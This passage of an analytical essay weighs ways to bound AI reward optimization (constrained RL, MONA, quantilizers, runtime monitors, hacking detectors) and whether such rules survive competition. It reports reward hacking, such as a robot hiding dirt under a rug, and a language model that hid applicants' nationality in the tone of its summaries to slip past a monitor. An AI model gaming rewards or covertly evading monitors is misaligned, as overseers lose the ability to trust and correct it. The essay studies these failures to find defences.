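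A new use is harder to notice because the system's fingerprint stays the same. If a hospital approved a pneumonia classifier for adults and a children's ward starts using it, the original test results don't cover the new patients. An inspector could find this by comparing recent cases with the conditions of use listed at approval, provided the hospital logs its cases.

Connecting a model to other software can undo a restriction without changing the model itself. If a programmer connects an advisory triage score to the appointment system, the score starts to determine appointments. Changing a language model's standing instructions or letting it send email can give it new abilities. The approval record should therefore list the programs that may read the model's output, the cutoffs they apply and the tools the model can use. An inspector can then compare that list with the installed system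 on each visit.

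## Could optimization be bounded instead of banned?

An approval record that lists a system's cutoffs and tools could also support a milder rule than a ban. Developers could keep training systems to maximize rewards, as long as something limits how far those systems can go wrong. The hypothetical discharge policy, which gained 62 points by keeping a patient 62 hours too long, is a useful test for each proposed limit.

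### Adding a constraint

Constrained RL keeps the reward and adds a second quantity, a cost, that the policy must hold within a budget:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the budget. On the ward, the cost could be 1 for every hour a patient stays after becoming fit to leave. Developers often simplify this by training on $r_t-\lambda c_t$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

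In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested the penalty on a simulated cleaning robot in a world of 25 cells, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or hide it under a rug. Its reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a sensor, up to 24. Trained on that reward alone, the robot reached 23, used the rug twice and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted 2 points for each use of the rug and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The retrained robot also reached 23, but it never used the rug and delivered two of the four loads.

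In this small world, the cost measures gaming exactly. The sensor's count rises by one whenever the robot covers dirt or picks it up, so the total rise equals the loads delivered plus the cost events. If a hard cap allowed at most $K$ cost events, the number of loads delivered would be at least the total rise minus $K$. Osei proves this but didn't train a robot under such a cap.

Some gaming remained after the penalty was added. The retrained robot's count rose by 3 with only two deliveries, so it must have finished still carrying a load, although Osei describes the policy as free of such behavior. Discounting may explain this. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 2-point penalty 14 steps away is worth about 0.98 points now, slightly less than the 1 point the robot gets for picking up the dirt.

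Osei also designed the penalty around the tricks the first robot had found, so it would not have applied to an unlisted trick. The robot needed 20 recorded episodes of cleaning without tricks, which supplied half of every training batch. Osei trained and tested the robot on a single layout.

*Correlated Proxies* argues that constrained RL "simply shifts the difficulty" from writing a reward to writing constraints. In the ward example, someone has to decide when each patient was fit to leave before the hospital can count needless hours. A limit on the average length of stay would be easier to write, but the policy could meet it by sending some patients home too early.

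### Letting people supply the foresight

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, shortens the horizon to a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a policy to choose

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r(s,a)+A(s,a)\big]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The policy can still act for the long term, but training favors only those long-term plans that make sense to the overseer. This is a partial answer to dosing researchers, who object that short-sighted policies ignore delayed harm.

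On the ward, a one-step policy gains nothing by keeping a patient to collect later points. But discharge earns 20 points and staying earns 1, so the policy would send everyone home in the first hour unless the overseer rated a premature discharge more than 19 points below staying.

In the method's loan experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always depended on nationality and agreed with the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

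With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary praised her low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, which meant "accept", and warned that she had hardly any disposable income when she was English, which meant "reject". The monitor detected almost none of this, but the model's score fell sharply when the researchers swapped nationalities and changed nothing else. The MONA model, trained with the same monitor and rewards, scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

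MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions a frozen model made from each summary, the trick with tone came back. MONA also can't prevent gaming that takes only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers. And it gives up good strategies that no overseer would have recognized in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring.

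*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried to automate the overseer, because people can't rate every action in a long training run. In the Camera Dropbox game, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and scoring twice. In the original MONA results, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary RL. With a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath's best automated overseer, built from two classifiers, also produced no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The agent may have been too incompetent to cheat, since Heath trained for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original.

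### Staying close to a trusted record

A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted source by reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the idea, which came from its researcher Jessica Taylor. If the trusted source takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most $D(a)/q$. For any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

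$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h]\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[h]$$

The discharge model that passed all four versions of a mandate was in effect a quantilizer. It copied the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 old hospital stays, so $q$ was 10%. If all 1,000 patients could have left at hour 10, but only 980 did and the other 20 stayed until hour 72, the reward would rank those 20 first.

| What the model copies | Patients kept until hour 72 | Needless hours per patient | Most the bound allows |
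|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 stays | 2% | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| The top half | 4% | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| The top 10% | 20% | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| The top 1% | 100% | 62 | 124 |
| Nothing (it maximizes the reward) | 100% | 62 | no limit |

At 10%, the model does ten times as much harm as the old ward but a fifth as much as a maximizer. The hospital would still do better to copy every stay from the old ward, because selecting for this reward doesn't lead to better decisions.

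Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization's guarantee is useful when the reward can underrate an action by only a limited amount. Otherwise, either plain imitation or full optimization has the better guarantee. In Carey's three game tests, quantilizers beat the maximizer every time but clearly beat imitation only once. In that game, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over.

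Repeated decisions weaken the bound. A system that picks from the top 10% at each of ten hourly decisions could make a harmful sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was in the record. To avoid this, the hospital would have to rank whole treatment plans instead of individual decisions.

A newer method subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy departs from a trusted one. *Correlated Proxies* tested it on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a reward that gave too much weight to the price of insulin. The trusted policy scored −72.6 on patients' health, in thousands of points, and a policy that only maximized the reward scored −599.0. The best penalized policy scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the correct reward. The penalty had to compare the glucose levels that patients reached. Comparing doses brought no improvement, because many slightly low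 doses add up to a dangerous glucose level. The −47.6 also came from the best of several penalty strengths, which a hospital would struggle to identify without the correct reward.

Hospitals would usually have only a model trained to imitate their doctors. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that such a model is a weaker restraint than the doctors themselves, because it can't fully rule out actions they would never take. It proposes a more cautious model that requests human help when uncertain, so the hospital would have to keep someone available.

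### A simple controller that takes over

Run-time monitors act while the system operates and don't change its training. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, called Simplex. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the equipment. When a monitor detects that the equipment is too close to a boundary, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains a version in which the switch depends on a prediction of what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the simple one acted from then on.

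Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 2 meters per second and brakes that slow it by 1 meter per second every second. It needs $2^2/(2\times1)=2$ meters to stop from top speed. If a monitor checks twice a second, the robot can travel another meter between checks, so the monitor must trigger the brakes when the robot is at least 3 meters from an obstacle. Even if the learned controller has a badly written reward, the robot will still stop as long as the monitor and brakes work.

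In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in a case study that such checks prevent collisions among a group of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) protected a mobile robot whose controller had learned by copying examples, so the method suits supervised models too. The method reduces the operating range, because the complex controller may go only where the simple one can recover.

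A delivery robot can stop safely, but some machines have no safe fallback. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), from Europe's space-standards body, gives the example of a lunar lander that uses AI to estimate its height. Firing the engines too late would cause a crash, and firing them too early would waste fuel. The handbook suggests running a conventional height estimate alongside the AI and comparing the two.

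Patient welfare is a much worse fit. No instrument measures it, some harm appears weeks later, and no treatment for septic shock is always a safe fallback. A monitor could enforce a maximum dose, but it would not stop the discharge policy, because that patient stays within every physical limit for all 72 hours. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that manage cloud computers, between shields, which usually enforce formally defined limits, and judgments about whether a proposed change makes sense, which remain probabilistic.

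### Detecting gaming during training

Developers could also let a policy optimize freely and watch for signs that it is gaming its reward. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six automatic detectors and ran them on 15 simulated environments. Experts checked 2,156 training episodes and found gaming in 21.3% of them. The detectors caught 81.7% of the gamed episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

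Those figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of honest episodes. If only 10 episodes in 1,000 involved gaming, the detectors would catch about 8 and raise about 60 false alarms. They also took an average of 12 episodes to detect gaming after it began. That delay hardly matters in a simulator, but on a hospital ward it could affect 12 patients.

The detector for specification gaming compares the reward with the true objective, which experts defined for each environment. A hospital that could measure its true objective this well could include it in the reward. Together, the researchers' remedies reduced gaming by 54.6% and performance by 9.1%, but the researchers expect worse results outside controlled tests.

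### What people still have to specify

Supporters of a mandate can reply that the last column of this table contains the original problem in five new forms.

| Method | Gaming it can prevent | Gaming it misses | Main cost | What people must get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained RL | Tricks someone has listed | Tricks nobody has listed | Some lost reward | The constraint |
| MONA | Plans that pay off over several steps | Tricks that take one step | Overseers' time and surprising good ideas | The approval |
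| Quantilizer | Behavior rare in the trusted record | Bad habits common in the record | The very best options | The record |
| Run-time monitor | Crossing a measured limit | Anything inside the limit | A smaller operating range | The limit and the fallback |
| Detectors | Gaming that someone stops after an alarm | About one gamed episode in five | False alarms | A measure of the true objective |

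Heath concedes the point for automated overseers, which are themselves proxies trained on limited data. The reply is fair, but it supports requiring narrow tasks only if a classifier's label is easier to get right.

On the ward, the label, the constraint and the approval all require judging whether a patient was fit to leave at a given hour. One advantage of the classifier is that clinicians can label old charts before training starts and discuss the cases they disagree on, and their random mistakes partly cancel out. A policy that maximizes a reward can instead learn to exploit such mistakes. If the constraint exempts patients who are waiting for test results, a policy that can order tests will get a higher reward by ordering more.

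The care program that used cost to represent need showed that systematic mistakes don't cancel out. The loan data are an even clearer case, because an ordinary supervised classifier that saw each applicant's nationality could match every label by discriminating openly. A rule that required supervised training would allow that classifier. The MONA model learned from rewards based on the same labels and didn't discriminate.

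For some decisions, it is easier to set a limit than to label the correct answer. Doctors can't specify the correct vasopressin dose for every hour, but they can agree on a dose that is clearly too high, and a monitor can enforce that limit. Below it, though, the policy would still optimize its reward. A policy trained on the OVISS reward, in which twenty small dose reductions offset one death, could harm patients without ever reaching the limit.

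## Would the restriction survive competition?

Every limit on optimization has a drawback, such as smaller energy savings from a cooling system or more work for an overseer, and a company that accepts the limit may lose business to one that doesn't. Researchers have argued about how strong this competitive pressure is since the early 2010s, mostly in a debate over whether AI should be a tool or an agent.

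### Tools, agents and services

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made the best-known case for building AI as a tool rather than an agent. Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticizing the organization that later became MIRI for assuming that advanced AI would have goals of its own. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, but a tool displays that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action and leave out the action.

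A narrow-task mandate that used this definition would limit only a system's decision authority. A reinforcement learning policy that recommends doses to an anesthetist would count as a tool, however it was trained.

Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that such developers would be knowingly ignoring ordinary caution, so security measures were needed to stop them. His answer implies that a restriction to tools would have to be enforced.

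The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that enforcement would always work against the market. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed, while rivals that remove staff from the process avoid that limit. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, Gwern reports that from about 2007 the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

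Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by restricting itself to answering questions, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument is about capability, but a regulator might accept a weaker system whose failures are easier to predict. Later experience supports both sides. Language models get much of their knowledge from predicting fixed text, and developers then use RL to make them better at reasoning and acting.

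In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) replied that customers want services, such as translation or spacecraft design, and that many bounded systems could together provide all of them. Developers could test each component separately and have some components check others. Drexler expected competition to favor direct AI control only where speed is critical, as in missile defense and high-frequency trading. In slower, higher-stakes decisions, people could keep control and lose little by doing so: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options."

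The AI services Drexler describes include reinforcement learning and task-focused agents, which a strict mandate would not allow. Drexler also concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that competition may favor advice designed to be appealing.

Hospital dosing falls between the two kinds of decision. A doctor has time to consider an hourly dose, so saving labor is a stronger reason to remove the doctor than speed. In a unit with 20 patients, an AI making hourly recommendations would produce 480 a day, and reviewing each for one minute would take eight hours. The hospital could save a full shift every day by letting the doses take effect automatically.

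### What supporters of tools propose now

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should build AI tools for particular purposes. In the institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he relies on accountability, guardrails and international cooperation to keep AI in that role. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he acknowledges that tools can be dangerous too, comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger, but argues that narrow systems and passive question-answerers would still be enormously useful.

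Yoshua Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes the formal safety case, published in July. Training never rewards the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers. The same property separates an X-ray classifier from a dosing policy, but this system could answer almost any question. The safety case depends on stated assumptions and doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

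LawZero is now working on such agents. In an April 2026 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise attributes the laboratories' interest in agents to what their users want. Bengio hopes to give an agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor. Still, Gwern's prediction looks stronger when a leading advocate of non-agentic AI decides that an agent is the next step.

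### What adoption data show

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change in the sectors a mandate would cover. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that new methods, products based on them and widespread use arrive at different speeds. They think AI will take decades to transform the economy, and that safety concerns are the main reason adoption lags in safety-critical work.

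Intensive care fits this description. *The deployment has already happened*, a 2026 commentary, cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of published intensive-care algorithms reach the bedside, and attributes this more to governance and infrastructure than to the algorithms themselves. Across the economy, according to August 2024 figures in Narayanan's slides *AI Normal Technology*, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey, 23% of respondents said their organizations were expanding the use of AI agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so for any single function.

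Evidence from software development supports Gwern's argument. Even *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes adoption there as "exceptionally rapid". Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface involved handing the task over to the AI, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat application. Programmers can test code before using it and can usually undo a bad change, so delegation is less risky for them than it would be on a hospital ward.

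The intensive-care figure is weaker evidence for a stable mandate than it looks. It covers narrow prediction models as well as treatment policies, so it suggests that hospitals adopt everything slowly, not that they prefer narrow tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, also points out that slow adoption doesn't mean the eventual change will be small. Hospitals may become less cautious as agents improve. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. Closing that gap would remove one reason for hospitals to wait.

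Some of these sectors already use agents. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) states that agents now advise patients, generate legal documents and delete databases in live systems, but it doesn't estimate how many organizations use agents this way.

### Two firms and a penalty

Suppose the restriction applies to two firms that sell dosing systems. Each can follow it or secretly break it to offer a product that sells better. The table gives their yearly profits, with firm 1's first.

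| | Firm 2 follows the rule | Firm 2 breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 follows the rule | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Firm 1 breaks the rule | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

Firm 1 earns 4 more by breaking the rule if firm 2 follows it, and 3 more if firm 2 breaks it. Both firms therefore break the rule and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had followed it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes the same race to the bottom between countries, which deploy risky technology early because they expect their rivals to do so if they don't.

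Now suppose a regulator detects a violation with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty $F$. Following the rule is better in both columns if

$$14-pF<10\quad\text{and}\quad 7-pF<4$$

The first condition requires $pF>4$ and the second requires $pF>3$, so an expected penalty above 4 is enough to make each firm follow the rule whatever the other does. If the expected penalty is between 3 and 4, each firm would follow the rule only if it expected the other to break it, so one firm would likely comply while the other would not.

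| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 80% | 5 |

At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than twice what a law-abiding firm earns in a year to deter violations. A small firm may not have that much to lose. If it would go bankrupt after losing 15, a fine above 15 adds no deterrence, and the regulator needs to catch more than 27% of violations.

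False accusations raise the required penalty further, because they punish firms that comply. With the better *Behavioral Canaries* test (67% of violators caught, about 10% of other models wrongly flagged), violating the restriction raises a firm's chance of being penalized by only 57 percentage points, so the penalty would have to exceed about 7 instead of 6. An innocent firm would lose about 0.7 a year on average.

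The temptation of 4 is an assumption, and it would differ greatly between sectors. It could be most of a firm's profit in high-frequency trading and negative in a hospital. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu point out that when insurers pay for each service, AI that improves patients' care can cost a hospital money by reducing the number of procedures. But a hospital paid by the day would profit from the discharge policy that kept patients until hour 72.

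The profits in the table also don't measure the effects on patients. If the forbidden system treats patients better, part of the extra 4 in profit reflects that benefit, and a penalty large enough to enforce the rule will prevent patients from receiving it.

### How the rule could wear away

A regulator can widen the permitted tasks one reasonable step at a time, as EASA did in moving toward RL. Karnofsky similarly suggested that developers of a tool that collects its own data skip particular human checks once those checks had worked as intended. But if a hospital dropped a check after 300 recommendations without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%, which is almost five a day at 480 daily recommendations.

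Developers can also chain permitted tasks together until they amount to a policy. Bengio explained to Wiblin how to get a policy from a pure predictor: ask how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then choose actions by the answers. For a patient in state $s$, the simplest version is

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a P(\text{survival}\mid s,a)$$

A hospital could use an ordinary supervised model to estimate survival under each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A rule on outputs would permit all 25 estimates. One more line of code could then pick the combination with the highest estimate and send those doses to the pump. The hospital would then have an automatic treatment policy, built without reinforcement learning, that favors any dose whose benefit the model overestimates. As with the tumor classifier that triggered biopsies, a mandate would apply to this system only if it covered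 the software around the model.

AI use can also shift to countries or products that the mandate doesn't cover. A company might first sell its dosing system in a country with lighter rules, or sell a general-purpose assistant and leave doctors to ask it about doses. The FDA reviews AI devices that have a medical purpose, so a strict rule for devices could push doctors toward products that nobody has tested for medicine. Delays to the EU's duties for high-risk systems prolong such gaps.

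American banking law once included a restriction that failed. The Glass–Steagall provisions of 1933 separated ordinary banking from most securities business, partly to protect depositors from speculative losses. One provision barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in underwriting securities, which means buying new shares or bonds from the issuer to resell them. Banks faced growing competition from securities firms and foreign banks, and asked for more freedom. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate could earn up to 5% of its revenue from otherwise restricted underwriting without being "principally" engaged in it. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. Meanwhile, American banks were underwriting securities through subsidiaries abroad. Congress repealed the provision in 1999, when much of the separation had already gone.

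Economists still disagree about whether the repeal contributed to the 2008 crisis. The law's wording is more relevant to a narrow-AI mandate, because "narrow" is at least as open to interpretation as "principally".

### What could keep it in force

Licensing is the strongest available tool because a company must produce evidence before it sells anything. It also allows a large penalty without a huge fine. If one of the two firms lost its license for three years, it would give up about 30 in profit, so a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

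The requirement for two pilots on an airliner shows that a restriction can last under this kind of system. Airlines would save money with fewer pilots, and manufacturers have sought approval to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise. American rules still require at least two pilots, and a study for EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet adequately show that flying with one pilot at the controls was as safe as the current arrangement. The rule is unusually easy to enforce because an inspector can count the pilots, an airline that broke it would risk its permission to fly, and pilots' unions have a strong interest in reporting violations. An inspector could not as easily tell how much reinforcement learning went into a finished AI model. Even in aviation, crews have shrunk before, when airlines stopped using flight engineers on new aircraft after a US presidential task force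 endorsed two-person crews in 1981.

Liability doesn't require anyone to define narrowness, because a firm pays for the harm its system causes. But victims have to prove their case. Suppose breaking the rule earns a firm 4 a year and causes harm worth 50 in one year out of five, or 10 a year on average. The firm will be deterred only if courts make it pay for more than 40% of that harm. Medsker and Virmani doubt that current law can do this, because many parties contribute to an agent's behavior and the agent can act faster than people can intervene. They note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, partly fills the gap. It applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, and in technically complex cases it lets courts presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is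 likely.

Compulsory insurance could solve the bankruptcy problem, since the insurer would pay what a small firm couldn't. It would deter violations only if insurers charged more for systems that broke the restriction, and they would need access to training records to identify those systems. But some insurers would rather avoid the risk altogether. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims.

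Public buyers can support a restriction by refusing to buy systems that violate it, but they can also press companies to drop one. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), a critical commentary, describes how the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 after the company refused to allow its AI to be used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. In defense, where the government is the main customer, a company will find it hard to maintain its own restriction if the government objects.

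Agreements between countries face the problem of the two firms without a regulator to impose the fine. Bengio proposes a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, promise not to use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. Members could try to enforce it by abandoning their own restraint if another country broke the agreement. With the profits in the table, and a factor $\delta$ that shrinks each later year's gains, a country does at least as well by complying as long as

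$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 14+\frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which works out to a $\delta$ of at least 4/7, or about 0.57. That assumes the other side notices within a year. If it takes two years, the requirement rises to 0.76, and if it takes four, to 0.87. Outsiders might notice an autonomous weapon in use fairly soon, but a country could hide the way it trained a model for much longer.
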